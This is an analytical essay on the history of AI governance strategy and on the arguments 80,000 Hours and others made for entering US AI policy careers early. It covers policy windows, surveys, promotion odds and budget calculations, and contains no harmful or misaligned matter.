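Open Philanthropy commissioned a more systematic attempt from the think tank Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance to take its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), and 107 responded in October and November 2022. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and suggested others. Rethink Priorities also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan for how humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI with lasting good results, and asked when they expected such AI to arrive and how likely they thought AI was to cause an existential catastrophe.

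Rethink Priorities' announcement of the survey, on 17 March 2023, contains no results. Readers had to request access to a summary and follow a policy on sharing its contents. In July MichaelA, one of the two authors, opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, but the policy still applied. These restrictions made the survey less useful as a public list of the goals the field favoured. Even a clear favourite would have shown only that these 107 people believed in the goal, not that it would do good.

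The survey also closed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a later comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement, a team member wrote that this and other events had greatly changed what AI governance needed and had opened several policy windows, short periods in which previously blocked changes become possible. The team member added that readers might now notice some odd omissions, but still recommended the survey as an overview for people who already knew the basics.

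### The proposals of 2023

This caution lasted a few more months. On 24 February 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Muehlhauser's at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that most of the ways governments could get involved in AI made him nervous. Governments find it harder than companies to get rid of rules that no longer make sense, and he thought they were far too concerned with building powerful AI before other countries did. His few suggestions were that governments avoid premature action (including more research into making AI more capable), hire people who understood the risks, gather intelligence on AI in other countries, and fund alignment research through existing science agencies.

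Less than eight weeks later, Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Most of the ideas concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and the chips used to train them. The US government would track advanced chips and require a licence to assemble them in large clusters. Developers would need another licence to build a frontier model, and would have to protect it from theft and submit it to strict safety tests, some run by an independent auditor. Large clusters would also have a way to shut down quickly, such as a power switch not connected to any network.

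These measures depend on each other. A company with an undeclared cluster could evade the other rules, and a regulator would struggle to enforce security requirements without knowing who is building frontier models. The other proposals included export controls on the models, mandatory reporting of certain incidents, clearer liability for harm, and an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate on safety. Muehlhauser also wanted public money for alignment research, which was the most concrete of Flynn's robust recommendations. But he wanted to fund only well-specified kinds, because loosely targeted funding could widen the gap between AI's capabilities and researchers' ability to keep it safe.

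Muehlhauser warned that none of the ideas was original to him or, to his knowledge, detailed enough to implement immediately, and that any of them might do more harm than good. He was also an unpaid board member of Anthropic, an AI developer to which many of these rules would apply, and held no shares in the company.

He left out some policies because he was unsure whether they would do more good than harm. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing and AI research in the United States. He now weakly opposed them because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he thought that more analysis could change his mind again. He omitted new global institutions because he had seen no proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective.

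He mentioned no breakthrough in strategy research, though he explained little of his reasoning. Recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for policy ideas. He generally thought the United States regulated too much, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who responded to a survey thought it had a reasonable chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The shortage of proposals seems to have eased partly because waiting for better ones had come to look more dangerous.

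*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., May 2023) reported a survey about what the leading AI companies should do. The researchers sent 50 statements to 92 experts from the companies, academia and civil society, and received 51 responses. They found overwhelming support for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside audits. Muehlhauser had described far more disagreement in 2021, but the survey's question was easier, since people can agree that a company should test its models without agreeing on which tests the law should require or what should happen if a model fails. By July there were so many collections of proposals that a forum contributor was maintaining a *List of lists of government AI policy ideas*.

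In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the legal think tank LawAI concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models and critical hardware would almost certainly require new legislation, though some existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act and the export regulations, might achieve parts of it. Politicians were also producing plans. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* mentions Senator Josh Hawley's guiding principles of June 2023, the Biden administration's executive order that October, and a framework for extreme AI risks that Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues released in April 2024.

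### What was on the table by 2026

In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Muehlhauser listed arguable examples of concrete progress on the worst risks: the European Union's then-draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, the network of government AI safety institutes, the companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He had been ambivalent about the export controls in 2023. He credited most of the progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes.

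By the summer of 2026 some people in the field were making the opposite complaint to Flynn's. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that a lack of policy ideas was no longer the main constraint. SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, gave the best company a score of 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%, so companies could improve a great deal without new ideas. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers, and acknowledged that this gave him an interest in the conclusion. He also cited a 2025 count of 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and argued that the field should now have at least as many advocates as researchers. Brundage had given priority to research in 2017.

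The measures Segerie wanted people to support were far more specific than Flynn's. Enforcement of the finished European code was due to begin on 2 August 2026. In the US Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to have frontier systems evaluated for loss of control before deployment and penalise those that did not. Over 200 of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation called for "red lines", limits that no AI developer or user may cross. There were also calls for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Segerie conceded that safety advocates were often much less united in their demands than industry lobbyists, who all wanted less regulation.

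The most ambitious plan was an international agreement to slow AI development, with real enforcement. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, first estimated that it would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 7%, but later raised the 7% to about 19%. The detailed version that he and others published in July 2026 depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

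Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests that advocates take the level of official interest as given, rather than concentrate on changing politicians' minds about the danger, and look for policies that also serve some other aim. For instance, AI-assisted vaccine development could appeal to a government that wants innovation and also protect against pathogens engineered with AI.

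No one had settled the old question of whether such policies would do good, either. Segerie admitted that he might be wrong about some kinds of regulation, and wanted funders to pay for research that could prove his strategy mistaken. He also answered critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty laws will lock in bad arrangements. Segerie replied that if the risk of an AI takeover is about 50%, the danger of doing nothing is far greater. This reply has some force, because a policy can reduce a 1% risk by at most one percentage point but could raise it by many, whereas a 50% risk has as much room to fall as to rise. Ball puts the risk much lower, so he may consider a law reckless even if Segerie considers it prudent.

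## Why enter policy work before governments took notice?

80,000 Hours was sending people into government years before it had much for them to propose there. It expected the important decisions about AI to come later, perhaps at short notice, and it wanted people who understood the subject to hold influential posts by then. The argument has four premises, which come from different writers:

1. Decisive moments come suddenly. Brundage warned in 2017 that nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, and the political scientist John Kingdon had argued in 1984 that governments are open to major changes of policy only briefly.
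2. Seniority takes years. Brundage wanted practitioners to seek increasingly senior posts, and in 2021 Muehlhauser advised people to build credibility over many years of service.
3. Early entrants face less competition. Todd's remark in 2021 about how soon new researchers joined the field's top 30 or so implies as much.
4. Views are easier to shape before interests harden. Brundage made this point too, as one of his reasons for starting work straight away.

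If all four are true, someone who hopes to influence AI policy should start before most officials care about it. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) therefore advised that a significant number of people build expertise in policy on AI's long-term effects.

The third premise is weaker for government than for research, which was Todd's subject. A department that has never thought about advanced AI has no posts for specialists in it, so someone who enters early competes with everyone else for ordinary jobs. The advantage comes later, if officials suddenly want advice on AI and few people can give it.

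The second and fourth premises are also in tension. Opinions about AI may be easiest to influence in the early years, but a newcomer is then too junior to have much say. By the time they can get a minister's attention, companies and departments may have decided what they want. Someone already senior who took up AI in 2017 could have had both advantages, but probably few of 80,000 Hours' readers were in that position.

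### Kingdon's policy windows

The first premise draws most on the work of Kingdon, who interviewed more than 240 people involved in US federal policy, mainly on transport and health. As Mucciaroni explains in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon thought three largely separate "streams" had to meet before an issue could reach the government's agenda.

One stream consists of problems. Officials ignore most of what is wrong until a figure such as the unemployment rate gets bad enough or a dramatic event forces them to look. Proposals, the second stream, develop separately among researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and lobbyists, who try out ideas on one another. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon compares these ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". They collide and combine,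 many fade, and the survivors go through a long "softening up" of speeches, bills and amendments. Politics, the third stream, changes independently of the other two, through elections, new administrations and swings in the public mood.

A policy window opens when a recognised problem, an available proposal and a favourable political climate come together. Someone still has to connect them, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. In *The opening of a policy window* (2022), Crossley quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared them to surfers who must be ready to paddle when the big wave comes. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open but most close before anyone can exploit them.

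80,000 Hours repeated the argument in Kingdon's terms in *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025). Its examples include the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the meat safety laws that followed four months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. It also cites restrictions on cigarette advertising, which came nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Nine years is long enough to earn a doctorate and gain seniority, so this example is weak support for the premise that windows open suddenly. The COVID-19 pandemic is a better parallel for AI careers, since it very quickly turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers. 80,000 Hours warned that people who switch to a subject only after its window opens may be too late, and gave the same advice in *Many AI policy careers won't matter*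 (February 2026).

But Kingdon thought that a policy window required a ready proposal as well as a well-placed person. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, stresses that attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a workable proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. In Kingdon's words, once the window opens "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". The advocates he describes wait in and around government with their solutions ready. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, had told its readers to take up positions and leave most of the solutions for later.

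An official in that situation may still get something adopted, but it could be very vague. Cairney gives the example of "prevention" policy in Britain. Politicians were enthusiastic about helping people earlier in their lives, before they needed costly public services, but there was little discussion of exactly how, so they ended up with a broad commitment that was hard to put into practice. Countries can sometimes save time by importing a policy already accepted elsewhere, but in 2019 there was hardly any policy on advanced AI to import.

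80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* lists as one advantage of government work that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. This is a fair reason to want capable people in government, since they can stop a department from botching a decent law. It is only a partial answer, though, because someone still has to write the law.

Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, applied Kingdon's theory to the risks of AI while the field was still small. They argued that legislatures and agencies often distort proposals or make them unworkable, and that AI governance researchers had given this too little attention. They wanted advocates to think about the order in which to attempt policies. A modest measure such as an advisory body might come first, because it uses little political capital and makes later measures easier. They also thought a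 basic income to offset unemployment caused by AI would probably become a national controversy between those who gained and those who lost, whereas safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and businesses. A junior official can learn these aspects of policymaking even while working on other subjects, and that knowledge would improve whatever proposals researchers eventually produced.

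Kingdon's theory is more useful as a description than as a forecast. Mucciaroni objects that the theory as a whole can't be proved false, because people in power must, almost by definition, have seen any issue that reaches the agenda as a problem. He also thinks it explains when agendas change better than it explains why. The theory gives no estimate of how often windows will open for AI or how long they will last. Some windows are less sudden than the surfing comparison suggests. Cairney cites Michael Howlett's quantitative study of Canadian politics, which suggests that elections are the most frequent source of windows. In the United States, election dates are known years ahead.

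### Critical junctures

Missing a policy window would matter much less if another always followed. The positioning argument therefore depends on at least one decision about AI being made at a critical juncture. Unlike most policy windows, a critical juncture is a moment when decisions are hard to reverse and shape what is possible later.

Mucciaroni describes how a policy choice can outlast the conditions that produced it. A law creates an agency, and the firms and officials who organise themselves around it then have a reason to defend it. Political scientists call this path dependency, and it could explain why the fourth premise holds. A rule about AI could be easy to influence in its first draft and almost impossible to change once an industry has invested in complying with it.

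The same mechanism can work against the people waiting. Mucciaroni notes that conditions that existed before a critical juncture may explain outcomes that seem to result from it. If companies had already settled the course of AI by the time governments took notice, a place at the meeting where officials finally acted would matter much less than it seemed to.

### Research as a way of preparing people

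Allan Dafoe, an Oxford political scientist, thought that people could prepare without a finished proposal. In *AI Governance* (2020), he argued that research affects the world in two stages. It first produces assets, which people such as company heads, generals and diplomats later use to make better decisions. These assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, as well as competent advisers with credibility and connections.

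Dafoe contrasted two views of where the value of research lies. On the "product model", it is mostly in written answers to specific questions, as with research to develop a COVID-19 vaccine. On the "field building model", which he preferred for AI governance, it is mostly in the researchers, who become more competent as they work, gain authority and contacts, and train younger colleagues and place them in jobs. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets other than the research product. For technical AI safety, he thought the product accounted for a larger share, but still less than half.

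Dafoe predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost guaranteed to fail. But he thought writing one could still teach people a lot, so that they would be "in position and ready to formulate a plan" when the time came. Kingdon wanted a proposal that had survived years of criticism to exist before the policy window opened, whereas Dafoe wanted people who could put one together when they saw the situation. In a footnote, Dafoe moved closer to Kingdon's view by accepting that written solutions become more important as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent. The difficulty is knowing when to switch from training people to drafting proposals.

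Dafoe's main example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But the negotiations depended on things that Wells could not have known, such as Soviet espionage and the institutional details of the United Nations. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American position, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe concluded that experts on many subjects had to be available, with trusted access to those in power.

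The attempt failed, so it is better evidence that the wrong people can ruin a plan than that the right people can save one. Bush and Oppenheimer also gained their influence by running wartime science, not through policy careers, so their case supports working for an AI developer at least as much as working in government. Dafoe showed no calculation for the 80% figure, and it was convenient for him because he led GovAI, a research centre that trained such people.

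### AI crunch time

In his 2021 advice, Muehlhauser wrote that AI crunch time, the years of the most consequential decisions, might last from 1 to 20 years. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the decisions, along with AI companies that had very large computing resources. A few semiconductor firms might matter too.

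While building credibility, people were to keep studying how they could help in various possible futures. Muehlhauser called the dates guesses and did not argue for them. They also cover a very wide range, since crunch time could be over by 2027 or continue until 2075. Someone aged 25 in 2019 would be 31 at the earliest likely start and 66 at the latest.

He added in a note that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time and might be hard to recognise that far in advance. This is a serious caveat to any plan to save all of one's influence for one period.

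### What Nunn–Lugar proves

The best historical case for having experts ready is the programme to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, an example Muehlhauser had used in 2020 to introduce Open Philanthropy's grants. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded the task force that produced Ash Carter's report, and Carnegie's president arranged a meeting with Senators Nunn and Lugar shortly before the report came out. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

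The two senators introduced their bill later that year, and it provided hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2013, the programme had eliminated 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 of their sites, in addition to the warheads.

This closely resembles Kingdon's account. There was an obvious problem, a proposal for dealing with it, and two senators willing to act. The episode shows that experts with access can help turn a crisis into law within a year. But Carter got that access while at Harvard, through a foundation president's introduction, rather than by working his way up the civil service. If anything, the episode supports funding a good research team and having contacts in the Senate.

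Carter could also draw on several decades of work on nuclear weapons and arms control, a much larger field than AI governance was in 2020. This is a single success, which a funder chose because it was inspiring. Muehlhauser did not say how many other task forces had briefed senators to no effect, or what Congress would have done without the report. The case shows that such an opportunity can exist, but gives very little evidence about the odds that a person preparing for one will get it.

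### A 25-year-old in 2019

An example with invented career stages shows how much depends on dates. Suppose a 25-year-old decided in 2019 to work on AI policy in Washington. People there spend three years in junior jobs, then seven in mid-level jobs, where they handle their own issues and draft proposals, before becoming senior. A doctorate takes six years but lets them skip the junior stage. The three junior years are close to 80,000 Hours' statement that a strong performer in Congress may go from intern to an influential role in two or three years. The other figures are guesses. The example also assumes that nobody leaves or gets stuck, so it makes promotion look much more likely than it is.

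| Window opens | Age | Straight into a policy job | Doctorate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29 | Middle level for 1 year | Still a student |
| 2027 | 33 | Middle level for 5 years | Middle level for 2 years |
| 2040 | 46 | Senior for 11 years | Senior for 8 years |

The doctorate is a bad mistake if the window opens in 2023. If it opens in 2027, the doctorate leaves the person with somewhat less experience, and by 2040 the choice hardly matters. On these assumptions, the two routes put the person at different levels only if the window opens before 2025 or between 2029 and 2032.

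The length of crunch time can matter as much as when it starts. If it starts in 2027 and lasts two years, it ends just as the person who went straight to work becomes senior. If it lasts 15 years, that person holds a senior post for 13 of them.

An official of the same age who had worked on telecommunications since 2019 would be just as senior. The early entrant to AI policy would hopefully know more about AI and have colleagues who thought of them when the subject came up. How much this helps depends on how quickly a capable official can learn the subject, and on how much of what people knew about AI in 2019 is still true when governments are ready to act. The advantage may be even smaller because 80,000 Hours advises people to consider entry-level jobs unrelated to AI.

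### What could go wrong

Short timelines are the most obvious threat to a ten-year plan. 80,000 Hours advised in November 2025 that readers who expected the main decisions within three to five years should work on AI sooner, perhaps through a short master's degree, a fellowship that would quickly place them in government, or a job on a congressional staff. In 2021 it had preferred graduate study in machine learning at a top school as preparation, but by 2025 it thought doctorates were generally not worth the time for people interested in policy. It still recommended some investment in career capital, except for readers who were highly confident that human-level AI was fairly likely by 2027 or earlier.

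80,000 Hours also said that people overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy more often than they underestimate it. This is encouraging for latecomers, but it weakens the second premise. If two or three years are enough, there is less reason to enter a decade before governments take an interest.

People who prepare early may also end up in the wrong institution. 80,000 Hours admits that it is hard to know which institutions will matter most in five years, and recommends building skills and contacts that are useful in many of them. Most congressional staff have to choose a party and stay with it, and political appointees usually leave when power changes hands. Someone who has spent 15 years advancing in Democratic politics may be in a think tank when a Republican administration decides to act. Civil servants stay, but appointees fill most of the top posts above them. A movement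 can spread its people across parties and departments so that a few are always well placed, but each person has only one career and so takes a much greater risk. Most people who follow the advice have a fairly small chance of being the one who is needed.

A long career may also change what someone wants. Institutions tend to promote people who share their aims, and White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them. At a hypothetical loss rate of 5% a year, about 81% of entrants would still have their original purpose after four years, 66% after eight and 34% after 21. A long wait could leave most entrants without their original purpose, even if they were promoted on schedule. Some of those who had changed by 2040 might have learned that they were wrong in 2019. Muehlhauser valued government experience partly because it teaches people what officials can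 and cannot do, and those lessons would probably change some people's goals.

Finally, people may wait for years and do nothing. The fear of promoting a harmful policy gave early entrants a respectable reason to keep quiet, but Kingdon's softening up takes work, and the proposals that survive are those that many people have already criticised and revised. Dafoe's advice to practise planning helps here, because an official can draft a licensing or inspection scheme and show it to colleagues without campaigning for it. Advocates can also help create a window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists lobbyists among the policy entrepreneurs who do this, along with "hidden" ones such as analysts and researchers.

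Individuals may have more power to shape policy in smaller governments. Cairney found studies of cities and regions in which one person influenced the problem, the proposal and the politics together, which is hard to imagine in Washington. 80,000 Hours now similarly argues that one capable recruit can have an outsized influence in American state governments because their staffs are small. In September 2025, California's governor signed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks.

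## How strong was the numerical case for a US government career?

80,000 Hours made its most detailed case for joining the US government in January 2019, in an article by Niel Bowerman, its specialist on AI policy. The EA Newsletter (2019) described it as the organisation's most in-depth article so far. The EA Forum announcement by 80,000 Hours listed the people Bowerman had talked to: three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staff, several outside advisers to government, and a number of AI researchers and foundation experts. 80,000 Hours concluded that there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise for roles that might one day let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy.

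The calculations behind that conclusion appear in the July 2023 revision, which mixes old and new figures. It also changed some of the claims. The 2019 text, in a passage reprinted by Giving Compass, acknowledged little sign of governments engaging with speculative, long-term risks. By 2023 that sentence was gone, and the article opened with President Biden calling for new AI laws. The warning about having little social impact had changed from "a chance" to "a significant chance".

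Bowerman gave four reasons for choosing this career. The US government is powerful and will probably be involved in advanced AI, individuals can achieve a lot inside it, it lacks people who understand AI, and government is a good career for other reasons too. The last is a kind of insurance, since an official who never works on AI could still help prevent pandemics or a war between great powers.

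The evidence for the second reason is partly anecdotal. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees interviewed could describe having a large positive effect, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours had not been able to check these stories, and people who leave government in frustration would probably tell different ones. The officials also said they did good more often by stopping a harmful policy than by starting a useful one.

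### Twenty senior officials

Bowerman thought that at least 20 senior offices would have a part in decisions about advanced AI, so the government should have at least 20 senior people who understood it. If a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, the number who should set out is

20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 people.

The estimated number of recruits depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of promotion. It falls to 100 if the chance is 20%, but rises to 400 if the chance is 5% and to 1,000 if it is 2%. A lower chance therefore raises the estimate, even though it makes the career worse for each recruit. The calculation estimates only how many people the field could use, so it can't show that anyone should choose the career. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the calculation ignores what recruits could achieve elsewhere.

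The article does not explain how the 10% was derived, and the figure is the chance of reaching any senior role, whether or not it involves AI. According to a footnote, very few political appointments have anything to do with AI. If only half of those promoted ended up in a relevant office, the answer would double to 400.

### An average of 6% of a career

Another estimate concerns the Senior Executive Service (SES), the top tier of the civil service, just below political appointees. In what 80,000 Hours calls a very simplistic model, only employees in Washington get promoted to the SES, and on average they spend 6% of their careers there. Over 40 years that is 2.4 years. Hardly anyone's career looks like this, because most employees never enter the SES and some spend decades in it. To get from the average to the chance of ever being promoted, one also needs to know how long members stay:

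chance of entering = average share of career × length of career ÷ years spent in the SES.

The headcounts in the article do not produce 6%, however. It puts the SES at about 7,000 posts and the Washington workforce at 370,000, and 7,000 ÷ 370,000 is 1.9%. Bowerman may have had a narrower workforce in mind, since about 117,000 employees would give 6%. The difference matters a lot, as the chances for a 40-year career show:

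| Years members spend in the SES | Chance of entering if the average share is 6% | Chance if it is 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 19% |
| 8 | 30% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% |

If a "senior role" means a position in the SES, the 10% chance fits the 6% figure only if members stay in it for 24 years on average. It fits the 1.9% figure if they stay for about eight, which seems more realistic. All these figures assume that nobody leaves government early, so the chance for a new entrant is probably lower.

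An individual's odds may be far from these averages. The workforce includes many people who do not want promotion, so an ambitious graduate should do better than average. 80,000 Hours guessed that its typical reader had more than a 6% chance of entering the SES, and thought that graduates of the best law and policy schools had particularly good prospects. It had collected no data on this and relied on what people in Washington generally believed. The nearest figures it had were for elections, although voters and civil service managers look for different things. It had estimated that Harvard and Yale law graduates who ran for Congress had a 1 in 12 to 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staff.

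Government career prospects can also change after someone takes the job. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the federal government had shed 385,000 employees the year before.

The average share is more useful for estimating how many entrants would be senior at the same time. If 200 people were spread evenly over the stages of a career, about 12 would be in the SES at any moment on the 6% figure, and about 4 on the 1.9% figure. Keeping 20 in the SES would take roughly 330 people on the first figure or 1,060 on the second. Two hundred would be enough only if everyone who reached the SES were there when the decisions about AI came up.

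### Millions of dollars per official

Bowerman also divided the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels of government. The revised article still gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, with a footnote saying that it had risen to $1.7 trillion in 2022. The table evidently uses the higher figure:

| Group | People | Using $1.2 trillion | Using $1.7 trillion | Printed in 2023 |
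|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $520,000 | $740,000 | $700,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $3.2 million | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $100 million | $142 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $300 million | $425 million | $425 million |

Each row assigns the whole $1.7 trillion budget to a different group, and the groups overlap, so the rows add up to $6.8 trillion. An appointee, the SES member below them and the employee below that member cannot all fully control the same money. 80,000 Hours acknowledges substantial double counting and describes the results as closer to an upper bound on average influence. It also guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior people. This is clearest in the first row,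 which assigns $700,000 each to a Cabinet secretary and a new clerk.

Even if done correctly, the division would give little information about AI. The Defense Department alone receives over $800 billion a year, almost half of the total. Its request for science and technology research in 2024, which included AI, was $17.8 billion, or about 1% of the discretionary budget. Officials also may not be free to redirect the money they oversee. If an appointee with a budget of $425 million can redirect 1% of it, that is $4.25 million, and the benefit is only how much better the new use is than the old one.

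Some of the most important decisions would cost almost nothing. Bowerman's example was negotiating an agreement to prevent developers from cutting corners on safety. 80,000 Hours' November 2025 guide instead compares institutions by their formal and informal powers. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced AI chips, and White House offices can steer agencies although they cannot make laws. This is a much better way to judge where an AI specialist could be useful, but it does not give a dollar figure per person.

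### Who would otherwise hold the job?

None of the three calculations subtracts what would have happened anyway. If the entrant does not take a senior post, someone else usually will, and the entrant's effect is the difference between their decisions and that other person's. Suppose an entrant has a 10% chance of reaching a post where an important decision comes up, and would improve on the likely alternative's decision one time in ten. The chance of making a difference is then

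0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

On average, two of 200 such entrants would change a decision for the better. A 1% chance may be well worth taking if the decision is important enough, but the case for the career then depends on how important the decision is and how much better the entrant's judgement would be. Figures for budgets and promotions don't measure either of these.

80,000 Hours included a similar objection in its own list of doubts. It did not know how much extra concern about AI's long-term effects would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official or appointee. Its best reason to expect a difference is the reported shortage of AI expertise, because without a specialist the post might go to someone who knows nothing about AI or stay vacant.

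In a 2019 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Miles Brundage, who had moved from Oxford to OpenAI, gave a reason to expect a smaller difference. He now thought the distinction between short-term and long-term AI policy was "super overblown", and said he was guilty of having spread it. The two kinds of work plausibly involve the same people and perhaps the same policy steps, such as building links between AI companies. If he was right, an able official who cared only about existing AI might do much of what a long-term specialist would.

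By 2026 the shortage looked uneven. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) still blamed slow hiring and uncompetitive pay for the government's difficulty in recruiting top AI talent. But policy fellowships drew many applicants, as the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows. Someone who wins a fellowship probably displaces an applicant with similar concerns, while an engineer who takes a government job may well fill a post that would have stayed empty.

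Political appointments also have a limited range of possible candidates. Dean Ball, the critic of hasty AI laws, was a senior AI adviser in the White House science office until shortly before his interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Someone following 80,000 Hours' advice might well have made different recommendations in that job. But an administration that wanted Ball would probably have chosen someone with similar views in his place, so a person who disagreed with him had little chance of being appointed.

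### The article's own arguments against

80,000 Hours thought the median person working on AI policy would have little social impact. Its case was about expected value, and it warned off people who would be demotivated by the high probability of achieving very little. For an entrant to have an outsized effect, five things had to be true:

- They are in the right place at the right time.
- They have the judgement and expertise to act well.
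- AI has major benefits or dangers.
- The problem of getting rival developers and states to cooperate can be solved, but not so easily that it solves itself.
- The development of AI includes critical junctures.

80,000 Hours thought it unlikely that all five of these would hold, but gave no probabilities. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 3%. At 80% each, it would be about 33%. Some of them are probably correlated, because AI that poses major dangers is more likely to force irreversible decisions.

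The history of international agreements supports both hope and doubt about cooperation. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, dramatically cut emissions of many ozone-destroying gases, while three decades of climate talks had not stopped carbon emissions from rising. 80,000 Hours suggested that AI might be easier to deal with than carbon if only a few developers could build the most advanced systems. It was more pessimistic about critical junctures, arguing that even if the Industrial Revolution was one, a clever and well-meaning person living through it would probably have struggled to improve its long-run effects.

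None of the three calculations subtracts anything for the harm an official might do. A careless official could damage the reputation of everyone associated with effective altruism. In a later review, 80,000 Hours rated the risk of inadvertent harm as higher in US government work than in most other AI governance careers.

### Government or an AI company?

The objection with the most practical consequences was that a better job might exist. The 2023 version generally recommends a policy role at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel or OpenAI over a similarly senior one in Washington. 80,000 Hours thought these companies would probably matter more to AI's development in the near term than the government would, and that they had fewer senior people sharing that influence. It also thought their staff would learn more about AI, spend less time on unrelated issues, and find it fairly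 easy to move into government later.

But the same article rates work inside key governments as more neglected than work at leading AI companies, which counts in favour of government by 80,000 Hours' usual method. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had said in the 2019 interview that OpenAI already employed many people who thought about the long-term effects of AI, whereas elections left officials little room to do so. In a discussion recorded afterwards for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Robert Wiblin was surprised that Clark seemed keener for people to join the government than to join him at OpenAI. Bowerman agreed with Clark that many more people should go into government "on the margin", and accepted his criticism that the article had too little on defence and intelligence. According to an EA Forum summary of a later 80,000 Hours interview, the journalist Ezra Klein also wanted experts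 to move to Washington and spend years getting to know people in government, instead of clustering in universities and AI companies.

Events since then have supported the claim that a company is a good place to learn. Tantum Collins, for example, worked at both DeepMind and the White House. But in 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, he judged that by late 2023 AI risk had become "top of mind" for almost everyone in government who dealt with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Moving between companies and government can also draw political criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes a senator's complaint that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration from the inside.

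By 2026 companies were still building the most advanced AI systems, but officials had far more to decide. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counted 1,346 AI bills introduced in 48 states that year, and said Congress relied on industry briefings and visiting fellows for much of its expertise. A company's policy staff can give those briefings, but lawmakers have good reason to discount them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by then calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies and for safety standards coordinated between developers and governments. A company can adopt such standards but can't impose them on its competitors.

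80,000 Hours wrote that its arguments for working at the companies did not rule out working in government later in a career, for example if the US government took a more active role in AI. On that reasoning, a company job was a good way to start in 2019, but by 2026 the case for moving to government was much stronger.

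## Did the leadership surveys show a shortage of AI governance talent?

Bowerman's case relied partly on a reported shortage of AI expertise in the US government. 80,000 Hours also had evidence of a shortage within effective altruism, from its regular surveys of the movement's leaders. In 2017 and 2018, when asked what the whole community needed, leaders named government and policy experts more often than any other kind of talent. These answers show that many leaders wanted more such people in the movement, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone had AI governance jobs they could not fill.

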